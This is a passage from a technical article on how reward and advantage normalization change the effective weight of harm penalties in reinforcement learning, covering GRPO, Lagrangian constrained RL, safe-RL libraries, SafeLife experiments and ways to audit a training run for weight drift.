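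Chen and colleagues also claim that pooling prevents α from controlling the penalty's relative strength. This is correct if relative strength means the penalty's share of the variation in the update, which is the other sense in which a weight can be preserved. But within a group, the exchange rate between the two terms stays as they wrote it, because their derivation divides both by the same number.

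The table gives the average over many small groups, which neither argument covers. The groups are of size eight, with w = 0.1 and a harm standard deviation of 1 in every group.

| Success rate | Subtract the mean, do not divide | Pooled (GRPO) | CorrGRPO | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

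These figures support Chen and colleagues' concern more than the ratio within a group does. Pooled GRPO gives harm more than three times its intended weight once the agent nearly always succeeds. Under separate normalization, the weight starts at half the intended value and gradually falls. The weight also depends on how much harm varies. If the standard deviation of harm falls to 0.1 at a success rate of 0.99, the weight rises to about 0.34 under separate normalization and about 3 under pooled GRPO. It stays at 0.14 under CorrGRPO and at 0.10 under subtracting the mean without dividing.

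The other objection to pooling, raised in *BalCapRL*, is that it discards information about how an answer earned its total. *GDPO* shows that pooling can also hide differences between totals. With two answers per group, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, as totals of 0 and 2. Normalizing each reward separately doubles the advantages in the second case, where one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither.

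The loss is real when it hides how much better one answer is than another. But some of the distinctions that separate normalization adds contradict the designer's weights. Adding a third shift, C, to the earlier pair of tied shifts shows this for w = 2:

| Shift | Deliveries | Bumps | Total | Pooled advantage | Separate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.58 | −1.31 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
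| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.15 | 0.15 |

Separate normalization ranks C above A, although C has the lower total, because within this group a bump cancels about seven deliveries.

Separate normalization does not always distinguish tied answers. In an example from *GDPO*, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so pooling gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, separate normalization also gives zero, because the standardized values of the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel when the code adds them. *GDPO* predicts non-zero advantages in this case.

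The case for normalizing rewards separately is strong when their weights have no meaningful units, as with agreement and confidence, because in a pooled sum the rewards' arbitrary scales determine which one the model learns from. When w instead states how many deliveries one bump should cancel, the numerator that Hu and colleagues preserve is worth keeping, and the remaining problem is that the divisor changes from group to group.

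### Groups with no harm or a single harmful event

A separate harm scale is unreliable when harm is rare. If no attempt in a group causes harm, s_h is zero and the harm term contributes nothing. If a noisy sensor gives the attempts slightly different readings, dividing by s_h scales that noise up to a standard deviation of 1. When exactly one attempt out of n causes harm, its standardized harm is (n − 1)/√n, however severe the harm was. Wang gives the same expression as the upper limit for any standardized value, which is about 2.5 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a batch of 64. With w = 2 and a group of eight, a bump (h = 1) and a serious injury (h = 100) would both lower the advantage by about 5, so each unit of harm from the injury would have a hundredth of the weight of a unit from the bump. Pooled normalization has the same upper limit, so an injury can't have an arbitrarily large effect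 on the advantage there either. But it divides delivery rewards and harm in the group by the same number, so the injury still cancels 200 deliveries.

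## When the harm weight is learned: Lagrange multipliers under normalization

A designer can set a limit on harm instead of choosing a harm weight, and let the algorithm find the weight. For the delivery robot, the limit might be an average of 0.5 bumps per shift. The algorithm then looks for the policy that earns the most task reward within that limit. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning.

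The usual method trains the policy on r − λ·h. Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a harm weight that the algorithm raises when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not. After each round of training, the code measures the average harm per episode, H, and compares it with the limit, d:

λ_new = max(0, λ + K·(H − d)).

K is a learning rate. With K = 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 if the robot causes 1.5 bumps per shift and falls by 0.05 if it causes none. λ stops changing when harm settles at the limit, or when λ reaches zero because the agent stays under the limit without any penalty.

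If training settles at the limit, the final weight, w*, is the task reward the robot would gain for each extra bump the designer allowed. If a slightly looser limit would bring two more deliveries per additional bump, w* is 2. A limit therefore implies an exchange rate between task reward and bumps, but the designer learns it only by training the agent.

### Why feedback can correct a drifting scale

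The multiplier update uses harm in its original units, here bumps per shift. Normalization can change how strongly a given λ affects the policy, but it does not rescale the bump count used in the update. If the effective weight falls too low, the robot exceeds the limit and λ rises until the weight is high enough.

Suppose w* is 2 throughout training. The table shows the multiplier that gives an effective weight of 2 at each of the three stages used earlier, with the scales of task reward and harm in brackets.

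| Multiplier needed | Early (2, 4) | Midway (10, 2) | Late (20, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Task reward only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Harm penalty only | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Separate | 4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Under separate normalization, λ falls eightyfold, which offsets the rise in effective weight that would occur if λ were fixed. Under harm-only normalization, feedback also keeps the agent from becoming more and more cautious, because λ falls once harm drops below the limit.

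The correction works only if the code counts harm before rescaling it. If a wrapper divides each harm value by s_h before the code adds up the episode's total, changes in s_h shift the limit on unscaled harm instead of the weight. A limit of 0.5 then allows 2 bumps per shift when s_h is 4 and 0.25 when s_h is 0.5.

### Lag and overshoot

Under the plain update, λ can rise only while the agent exceeds the limit. Suppose the code normalizes only the task reward, and s_r falls from 20 to 2 because the robot temporarily can't make deliveries. The multiplier then has to rise from 0.1 to 1. With K = 0.01, the excess harm must add up to 0.9/0.01 = 90 over the updates, for example if the robot bumps bystanders half a time too often per shift for 180 updates. When s_r grows instead, λ has to fall, which it can do only while the robot causes less harm than the limit allows, and the robot misses deliveries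 it could have made within the limit.

Harm-only normalization makes the lag worse, because the effective weight falls as bumps become more common. If s_h rises from 0.5 to 4, λ must grow eightfold to restore the old weight.

Some code updates λ with Adam. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, gives an example with a learning rate of 0.035. Once Adam has adapted to the size of the violations, each step is close to the learning rate, so λ would take about 26 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, whether a robot was one bump over the limit or ten.

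Feedback can also overshoot. Because λ accumulates past violations, it keeps rising while harm is above the limit, even if harm is already falling. It therefore peaks just as harm returns to the limit, and the policy then faces a heavier penalty than it needs. Harm drops well below the limit, λ declines, and the cycle can start again. Stooke and colleagues recognized this as integral control, a method from control engineering that responds to the accumulated error. They added two faster responses:

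λ = max(0, K_P·(H − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D).

I is the running sum of H − d, with a floor of zero. D is the recent rise in harm, or zero if harm has fallen. The K_P term responds to the current violation, and the K_D term responds to a rise in harm that may lead to one.

In most of the tests with simulated robots, the plain method produced oscillations or a slow recovery from overshoot. Adding the K_P term damped these swings while keeping task reward high. Raising K_I alone could also remove them, but at high K_I the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less task reward. In one test with a four-legged robot, the K_D term prevented overshoot.

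### A multiplier without fixed units

The right values for K_P, K_I and K_D depend on the units of the task reward. If a designer multiplies every task reward by 10, the best policy within the limit stays the same, but w* becomes ten times larger. For training to proceed as before, the starting multiplier and all three settings must also be ten times larger.

Stooke and colleagues tested this in 2020 on PointGoal1, in which a simple simulated robot moves to a series of goals among hazards. They multiplied the task rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10 and kept the limit at 25 and the controller settings unchanged. The three runs learned very differently. With the largest rewards, training proceeded as if the controller settings were a tenth as large, and the multiplier had not reached its full value by the end. In a further test with integral control, changing K_I in proportion to the rewards made the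 runs alike again.

Their gradient-ratio correction, described earlier, made the three runs nearly identical, including their multipliers. With it, the policy follows the task gradient minus λ·β times the harm gradient, up to a common factor, where β is the ratio of the task gradient's length to the harm gradient's. An alternative that compared how far each objective would move the policy's action probabilities also worked, but gave less uniform results. Stooke and colleagues suggested that running normalization of rewards and costs might have a similar effect, and left it for others to investigate.

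The effective weight on harm under this correction is λ·β. If the task gradient has length 6 and the harm gradient has length 2, then β is 3, and with a multiplier of 1, one bump cancels the reward from three deliveries. If the task gradient shrinks to length 1, β falls to 0.5, and with the same multiplier, one bump cancels only half the reward from one delivery.

At the best policy within a binding limit, the task gradient equals w* times the harm gradient, because any further gain in deliveries would push bumps over the limit. The ratio of their lengths is then w*, so β is w* and λ is 1. The correction therefore makes 1 an obvious starting value for λ. The final multiplier no longer measures the exchange rate between deliveries and bumps, because β now does. When gradients are estimated from samples, β also reflects noise, so even the product λ·β is only an estimate of the exchange rate.

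### One-sided normalization in a safe-RL library

A few lines of library code can also make a multiplier lose its units. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has separate switches for standardizing reward advantages and cost advantages. With both on, the code subtracts the mean from each kind of advantage but divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation. The code comments describe the two operations as the same trick.

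The buffer that OmniSafe uses for a single environment contains the same lines. Both switches are off by default there, so a run receives this treatment only if other code or a configuration file turns them on. The effect on λ follows from how OmniSafe combines the two advantages in its Lagrangian version of PPO:

(A_r − λ·A_h)/(1 + λ).

If s_A is the standard deviation of the reward advantages before scaling, the effective weight is λ·s_A. Dividing by 1 + λ affects both terms equally, and centring the costs has almost no effect, for the same reason as in ordinary PPO. To hold the effective weight at 2, the multiplier has to be 4 when s_A is 0.5 and 0.5 when s_A is 4.

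The code can still find these values because it updates λ from the logged cost per episode. The one-sided division even helps when task rewards change scale. If they all become ten times larger, w* and s_A both grow tenfold, so the multiplier that meets the limit stays the same.

Reading λ as an exchange rate is risky. Suppose a run ends with λ = 0.1 and reward advantages with a standard deviation of s_A = 20. If an engineer copies 0.1 into a new reward function as a fixed weight and trains without normalization, harm gets a twentieth of the weight it had in the original run. Similarly, two runs that both end with λ = 0.5 have effective weights of 1 and 10 if their reward advantages have standard deviations of 2 and 20.

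SafePO can normalize observations, rewards and costs separately. Its developers found that normalizing observations consistently improved results, but normalizing rewards did not always help, especially in two tasks that limit the speed of a walking or hopping robot. Their example code normalizes only the observations. They do not explain the mixed results for rewards, but one possible cause is that reward normalization changes the multiplier the agent needs while the multiplier's starting value and learning rate stay the same.

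### Do agents meet the limit?

Feedback restores the effective weight only to the extent that training brings harm to the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using eight simulated robot tasks with two limits each. They compared the plain update, a version of Stooke and colleagues' controller without the K_D term, and a fixed multiplier chosen for each limit from earlier runs. Each result is an average across ten random seeds over the last 5% of training.

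No method was consistently best. Average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 settings with the plain update, 7 with the controller and 7 with the fixed multiplier. Many of these violations were small, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. The largest relative to its limit came from the controller in PointGoal1, where the cost averaged 27.5 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one controller setting, with K_I = 0.0001. At that value, an excess of 17.5 adds less than 0.002 to the multiplier per update, so the controller may have been too slow.

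Some runs can also exceed the limit even when the average cost is within it. In one task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave a mean cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

They also trained agents at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. The slope of the curve at a given cost is w* for a limit set at that cost. In PointCircle1 the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it, so tightening the limit from 100 to 50 would give up far less return per unit of harm avoided than tightening it from 20 to 10. In PointButton1 the curve was close to straight. On a perfectly straight curve, every cost has the same w*, so a small drift in a fixed weight could move the agent from one end of the curve to the other.

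The multiplier that met a given limit varied greatly between tasks, although every run used the gradient-ratio correction. Under this correction, the exchange rate varied even when the multiplier was fixed, because β changed during training. With exact gradients, a multiplier below 1 would keep favouring the task until there was no more task reward to gain, and a multiplier above 1 would favour safety in the same way. Noise adds to both gradient lengths and probably weakens this effect, which may be why the agents still reached intermediate trade-offs. The noise could also have contributed to the large differences between seeds.

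### Constrained GRPO and its effective multipliers

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines harm limits with GRPO. Each cost is 1 if an attempt breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the designer can state a limit as a rate, such as 1% of attempts. The method keeps the weight on the task reward (λ_R) and the multipliers on the costs positive and makes them add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

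They compare pooled normalization, which they call scalarizing rewards, with separate normalization, which they call scalarizing advantages. Let Z_R and Z_k be the standardized task reward and the standardized cost k, and let S be the weighted sum. Their Theorem A.3 rewrites the pooled advantage as

A = (λ_R·σ_R/σ_S)·Z_R − Σ (λ_k·σ_k/σ_S)·Z_k,

where each σ is a standard deviation within the group. They call the factors in brackets effective multipliers. Under separate normalization, these factors are simply λ_R and λ_k.

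These effective multipliers measure each term's share of the update, not the exchange rate in original units. Suppose an agent must reach a goal without touching lava, with multipliers of 0.7 on the goal and 0.3 on lava. Early in training, it reaches the goal in 50% of its attempts and touches lava in 50%. Later, it reaches the goal in 99% and touches lava in 20%. The table assumes large groups in which the two outcomes are independent.

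| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: effective multipliers on goal and lava | 0.92 and 0.39 | 0.50 and 0.86 |
| Pooled: goals that one lava contact cancels | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Separate: effective multipliers on goal and lava | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| Separate: goals that one lava contact cancels | 0.43 | 0.11 |

The effective multipliers swap order under pooled normalization, although the exchange rate stays the same. With separate normalization, the effective multipliers stay constant and the weight on lava falls to a quarter of its previous value.

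Girgis and colleagues also derive how the policy gradient responds when one multiplier changes. Under pooling, the change alters both the term it weights and the shared divisor σ_S. They say this changes the relative weights of the task reward and the other constraints, but a shared divisor can change relative weights only between groups.

A more serious problem is that a learned multiplier can cancel when only one cost varies within a group, as the weight did for Wang's agents. The algorithm can then lower the multiplier almost to zero without weakening the penalty in that group. Separate normalization avoids this, because λ multiplies the cost after the division.

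### The gridworld test

Girgis and colleagues trained an agent on a 10-by-10 grid in which a fifth of the squares were lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and had a battery that ran down unless it stopped to recharge. The limits were 1% each for touching lava and letting the battery run low. Training used groups of eight attempts and five random seeds.

With separate normalization, both rates rose towards their limits as the multipliers adjusted, and learning was more stable across seeds. With pooling, both rates fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective multipliers were larger and fluctuated widely, and near 150,000 steps the effective multipliers for the goal and lava swapped order by size. The pooled agent was therefore safer than the limits required, but it reached the goal less often.

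A sweep over fixed weights gave a similar result. Under pooling, a weight of only 0.01 on lava reduced lava contact almost to its minimum, while separate normalization allowed gradual control. Cancellation would produce this pattern, because when every attempt in a group reaches the goal, or none does, the lava penalty applies at full strength whatever its weight. Girgis and colleagues attribute the problem to the changing effective multipliers and did not test cancellation on its own.

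### Driving and mathematics

The second experiment used NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, and a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path over the next four seconds. The task reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The constraints required that in 99% of cases the car avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction. A scene scores zero if the car breaks one of these rules or runs a red light. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car may start off course.

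| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Stays on drivable area (Stage 1) | Progress (Stage 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Fixed informed weights, pooled | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Fixed informed weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Constrained GRPO, pooled | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
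| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

The informed weights put 0.8 on staying on the drivable area, the rule the original model broke most often, and 0.05 on the task reward. Both agents trained with these weights still made more progress and left the road more often than the original model. Learned multipliers helped under either normalization scheme. In Stage 1, they also made the choice of scheme matter less, since separate normalization added 0.160 to the score with fixed weights but only 0.031 with learned ones. In Stage 2, its advantage grew from 0.035 with fixed weights to 0.080 with learned ones, so learning the multipliers did not reliably make up for the difference between schemes.

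During pooled training, the multiplier for the drivable area rose to almost 1 and the weight on the task reward approached zero. But the car stayed below its 99% target and kept making more progress for much of the run. Cancellation could also explain this, because in a group where every attempt obeys the rules, only the task reward varies, and pooling gives it full strength no matter how small its weight is. With separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions later increased, the algorithm raised their multiplier and lowered the one for the drivable area.

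PPO with Lagrange multipliers had the highest Stage 2 score and fewer at-fault collisions than either version of Constrained GRPO in both stages. However, it made less progress and needed a critic. No trained model reached 99% on every constraint in the test scenes. Girgis and colleagues report one score per method and no spread across runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The third experiment used the GSM8K mathematics problems. The task reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The limits on correctness differed by model size because an unattainable target can stall training.

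| Model size | Target for correct answers | Pooled | Separate | PPO with Lagrange multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Separate normalization did better than pooling at every model size, and PPO did slightly better than both for the largest model. The pooled 7-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers, averaging 120 tokens against 257 with separate normalization, and got more of them wrong. Girgis and colleagues report that all the models met their targets on the training problems and describe the difference on test problems as small, but it is about 22 percentage points for the pooled 7-billion-parameter model. A limit that holds during training may therefore fail on new cases, whatever the normalization.

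### What a single multiplier cannot correct

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalization does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective. This matters less than it would with a fixed weight, because the designer sets a limit on harm rather than a rate for trading harm against reward. But a single multiplier can correct only the overall level of the penalty, and group normalization also makes that level vary between start states.

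Suppose the robot bumps into someone in half of its attempts from the lobby and 1% of its attempts from the corridor, and deliveries vary equally in both places. The standard deviations of harm are 0.5 and about 0.1. Under separate normalization in large groups, a bump in the corridor therefore counts about five times as much, relative to a delivery, as a bump in the lobby. Changing λ scales both weights by the same factor, so the fivefold ratio remains. The robot could meet its limit on average harm by being too careful in the corridor and too careless in the lobby, and make fewer deliveries than the limit allows.

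Clipping creates a similar problem. If the code clips an injury to the same value as a bump but checks unclipped harm against the limit, injuries raise λ. The higher multiplier penalizes bumps and injuries equally, so the robot becomes more careful in general without learning that an injury is worse than a bump.

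## Measuring whether the weight has drifted in a training run

An agent can become less careful because its harm weight has drifted, because its designer scheduled a change in the weight, because its surroundings changed, or because it is still learning. Its behaviour alone seldom shows which of these is the cause. Logging and a replay test require few resources and can find where in the code the weight changes, but only retraining can show whether that change affected what the agent does.

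### SafeLife, where the penalty rises by design

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a set of grid levels for testing side effects. Cells on the grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so disturbing one cell can destroy a whole pattern. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates on a blue goal square, 1 for each unwanted red cell it removes, and 1 for reaching the exit. Green patterns stand in the way and earn the agent nothing, so the task reward gives it no reason to spare them.

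Some of the PPO agents trained with a simple penalty. They lost λ for each cell that departed from its starting state and got λ back if they restored it. Wainwright and Eckersley raised the penalty slowly to its maximum during training. Partway through, they also began to raise the share of each level that the agent had to complete before leaving, up to 30%.

They measured task completion as a share of the points available. To measure side effects, they ran each level for 1,000 more steps after the agent had finished, and did the same with a copy of the level in which the agent had never acted. They then calculated how much they would have to move, add or remove green cells to turn one outcome into the other. A score of 0 means the agent left the green patterns intact, and a score of 1 means it destroyed all of them. The table shows results on levels without random growth, where each agent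 played 100 fixed levels ten times.

| Maximum λ | Building: task completed | Building: side effects | Removing: task completed | Removing: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Each row describes a single agent per task, so small differences mean little. But doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 cut the builder's side effects by about a third, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 changed almost nothing. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sharper response in a removal task with randomly growing patterns. λ hardly mattered there until about 0.35, above which task performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to near zero. An agent in the flat part of such a curve would behave the same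 even if its harm weight had doubled.

### What to log

At every policy update, the training code should record the following:

| Quantity | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Task reward and harm per episode | Separately, in original units, before any wrapper changes them |
| s_r and s_h | The numbers that the code actually divided by |
| Clip fraction of each term | Only over steps where that term is not zero |
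| Scheduled weight | The value of w or λ in force at that update |
| Effective harm weight | Calculated from the scheduled weight and the scales |

Recording harm may take extra code because many environments return only one combined reward. According to SafeLife's documentation on PyPI, *Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*, its environment also returns a dictionary of extra information at each step. A penalty wrapper could store h there.

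Separate records matter because a combined score can stay constant while the agent does more damage. The benchmark page, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, lists success, reward, episode length and side effects separately, and combines the last three into

score = 75·reward + 25·(1 − length/1000) − 200·side effects.

If an agent's reward rises by 0.2 and its side effects rise by 0.075, the two changes cancel and the score stays the same.

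If the designer has scheduled the weight to rise, a rising effective weight is not by itself a sign of drift. The auditor should divide the effective weight by the scheduled weight and check that the ratio stays at 1. For example, if the schedule raises w from 0.2 to 2 but the effective weight rises from 0.2 to 8, the ratio goes from 1 to 4. The schedule accounts for a tenfold increase, and the remaining factor of four is drift.

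Logging means recording a few extra numbers per update. Its weakness is that the effective weight has to be calculated with a formula, so an auditor who overlooks a clip or a second normalizer will get the wrong weight at every update.

### Replaying fixed transitions

The auditor can also measure the weight directly. Before training, they save a set of transitions (single steps of experience) with known r and h, including some that differ only by one delivery or one bump. At each checkpoint, they load the saved normalizers, freeze their statistics and pass the same transitions through. The effective harm weight is the drop in the signal from an extra bump divided by the rise from an extra delivery.

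Late in the robot's training, when the scales are 20 for deliveries and 0.5 for bumps, separate normalization turns an extra delivery into +0.05 and an extra bump into −4, so the measured weight is 80. Pooled normalization with a scale of 20 gives +0.05 and −0.1, so the measured weight is 2. The set should also contain a fall, an injury and a bump while the robot unloads a trolley, because a clip may affect these but not an ordinary bump.

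For GRPO, the auditor can replay whole recorded groups and fit the advantages in each one to a + b·r − c·h. The ratio c/b is the weight on harm within that group. Small groups can shift the overall weight even when every group's ratio is correct, so the auditor should also average b and c over many groups. The average of b should count groups more heavily when r varies more within them, and the average of c should do the same for h. The overall weight is the average c divided by the average b.

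Some penalties change before they reach any normalizer. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that could smash vats, either to take a shortcut or to free someone trapped inside. They calculated both the side-effect penalty and a bonus for helping others from value estimates that the agent kept updating. The penalty for smashing the same vat can therefore differ between checkpoints. To catch this, the auditor has to save the raw states and recalculate h at each checkpoint.

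A replay takes seconds, but only if the run saved its normalizer statistics with each checkpoint. It measures the signal that reaches the policy update, so it can't show whether the agent's behaviour changed as a result. It also leaves out later steps, such as a limit on gradient length.

### Multiplying the task reward by ten

An auditor who can't inspect the normalizers can retrain the agent with every task reward multiplied by 10. If the weight is fixed and nothing is normalized, a bump should then cancel the reward from a tenth as many deliveries, and the robot should become less careful. If its behaviour stays the same, a running scale has probably divided out the factor of 10, so the weight acts in standardized units. Stooke and colleagues ran a version of this test with learned multipliers.

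This test detects only scaling of the task reward. A second experiment, which multiplies the harm penalty by 10, detects scaling of the harm penalty. The table shows how each change affects the number of deliveries that one bump cancels, with behaviour held fixed and after the running scales have adjusted.

| Where the code normalizes | Task reward × 10 | Harm penalty × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, or pooled | One tenth | Ten times |
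| Task reward only | No change | Ten times |
| Harm penalty only | One tenth | No change |
| Separate | No change | No change |

Unchanged behaviour is weak evidence on its own, because the agent may behave the same across a range of weights, as SafeLife's agents sometimes did. The auditor should also train with w cut from 2 to 0.2. If the behaviour still doesn't change, the task is too insensitive to w for the test to be informative.

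Behaviour can also change when the exchange rate between r and h has not. In Stable-Baselines3, PPO can optionally clip changes in the critic's predictions, and the effect of this clipping depends on the reward scale. Ray, another open-source library, has a similar setting, and its documentation advises increasing it when large values are expected. Larger rewards might therefore change behaviour by making the critic learn less well. Multiplying both r and h by 10 tests for this, because it doesn't change the intended trade-off.

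With five seeds per setting, testing the larger task reward, the smaller weight and the joint rescaling takes 15 new runs, and the harm test takes five more. These 20 runs show only how the code treats units. Whether the weight drifted in the original run depends on how far the scales moved, which the log records.

### Freezing the scales

To find out whether drift changed the agent's behaviour, the auditor needs a control run in which the weight is fixed. The control run starts from the same seeds, or from a shared checkpoint, with s_r and s_h held constant.

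Freezing the normalization scales keeps the effective weight at its current value. Under separate normalization with scales of 10 and 2, a written weight of 2 gives an effective weight of 10. To get the intended effective weight of 2, the auditor must lower the written weight to 0.4, because 0.4·10/2 = 2.

Two runs with the same seed begin with the same network and the same experience, but they diverge once their updates differ, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. If bumps per shift have a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds, the difference in means between two groups of five runs has a standard error of about 0.19. A difference of less than roughly 0.4 bumps could easily be chance.

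Freezing s_r also lets the updates grow as returns grow, which may impair learning for reasons unrelated to the weight. A third set of runs can control for this by using pooled normalization, which keeps adapting the size of the updates while holding the exchange rate at 2. If the agent causes less harm in both the frozen and the pooled runs than in the original runs, the changing weight is the likely reason.

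Running five seeds for each of the two controls adds ten runs. Starting them from a checkpoint halfway through training halves the added training, but the comparison then misses any effect of earlier drift. The comparison also can't show that 2 was a sensible weight.

### Other reasons for a changing balance

Some designers change the weight on purpose. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. During training, the penalty's weight λ rose linearly from 0.001 to a default of 0.1, so that the agent would learn its task before side effects were penalized heavily. Too large a penalty would have led it to do nothing. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) phases out its penalty and the matching bonus for compliance once agents reliably follow the rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ of attainable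 utility preservation with one that the algorithm calibrates as it runs.

A ramp in λ may also have no effect. If the code multiplies harm by λ and then divides the product by a running estimate of the product's scale, λ cancels once the estimate has caught up with the change. The replay test would then show a steady effective weight while the scheduled weight rose a hundredfold.

The amount of harm an agent does can change a great deal even when harm has no weight in the reward. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) trained SafeLife agents to build patterns with no penalty for harm. They tested each agent on 13,000 episodes.

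| Agent | Share of available reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 10 million steps | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Harm can rise and then fall as an agent learns, even if the weight on it doesn't drift. PPO agents caused a quarter fewer side effects at 10 million steps than at 5 million, although the harm weight was zero throughout. They did the most damage in episodes where they earned between 20% and 80% of the available reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that in these episodes the agent only partly knew what to do.

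Exploration also contributes, since PPO agents that explored more of the board in the same experiments caused more side effects. Engineers can deliberately change exploration during a run by scheduling the entropy bonus in Ray. An auditor can remove this influence by testing every checkpoint with the same exploration setting. Fixed test levels also help, because SafeLife's training levels typically get harder over time.

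Harm per delivery needs particular care because the number of deliveries changes. A robot that bumps one person per shift causes 0.5 bumps per delivery when it makes two deliveries and 0.05 when it makes 20, even though it is no more careful.

Discounting reduces the effective weight on delayed harm. Wainwright and Eckersley used a discount factor of 0.97, under which harm that arrives 50 steps after an action counts for 22% as much as immediate harm. If the delivery robot parks a trolley in a corridor and someone walks into it 50 steps later, a harm weight of 2 is effectively 0.44 when the robot chooses where to park. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 1.2. An engineer who changed the discount factor during a run would therefore change the effective weight on delayed harm without changing the harm weight itself or any normalizer.

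### What side-effect papers disclose

Wainwright and Eckersley specify the network, the discount factor and the penalty, but they don't mention reward or advantage normalization, and they refer readers to the code as the definitive description of SafeLife. The values of λ in their results are therefore the weights as written, before any normalization. The published settings for the 2020 work on attainable utility preservation list the optimizer and a limit on gradient length, but not reward or advantage normalization.

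*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) gives more of the information an auditor needs. Its agents learned skills such as collecting a resource without trampling plants, and stored action values in a table instead of a neural network. The penalty for changing something outside the skill's target is λ times the size of the change, divided by the largest possible change. That divisor is fixed, so it cannot cause drift, and the paper reports no running normalization.

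However, two of the paper's three algorithms take the skill reward from a predictor that learns to recognize which skill the agent is using. With 16 equally likely skills, this reward can rise from about 0 for an untrained predictor to at most log 16, or about 2.8. As the predictor improves, the reward for the same outcome grows while the penalty stays the same size. The written weight, λ, is also uncertain, because the main text gives it as 10 for these two algorithms and an appendix gives it as 4.

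Tong and colleagues trained agents with whole reward terms removed. On their simplest map, an agent trained without the side-effect penalty left 4% of vats intact, compared with 99.5% for an agent trained with it. When someone was trapped inside a vat, an agent with the full reward smashed it and rescued the person in almost every episode. These results are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they show that the penalty and the bonus for helping both affected behaviour, but not how much each counted earlier in training.

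Li and Shi's work is closest to the case of separate normalization. They trained language-model agents with one signal for completing the task and another for rule violations, normalizing the two separately before combining them. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode over five seeds. Task success was low in both cases, at 10% with the penalty and 12% without it.

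This is good evidence that the penalty made the agents safer, because they also took about three times as many productive actions. But it cannot show whether the weight held steady, because the comparison is between training with and without a penalty. The final count would be low even if the weight on a violation had risen as violations became rarer, which it could have. No published side-effect experiment appears to keep the penalty fixed and vary only the normalization.

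### Diagnosing the delivery robot

The robot trains with w = 2, and its code normalizes only harm. A new route opens through a busy canteen, and harm per delivery rises. The log contains the following:

| | Deliveries per shift | Bumps per shift | Bumps per delivery | s_h | Effective harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the route opened | 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4 |
| First shifts afterwards | 22 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 4 |
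| After the scale adjusted | 26 | 6 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.5 |

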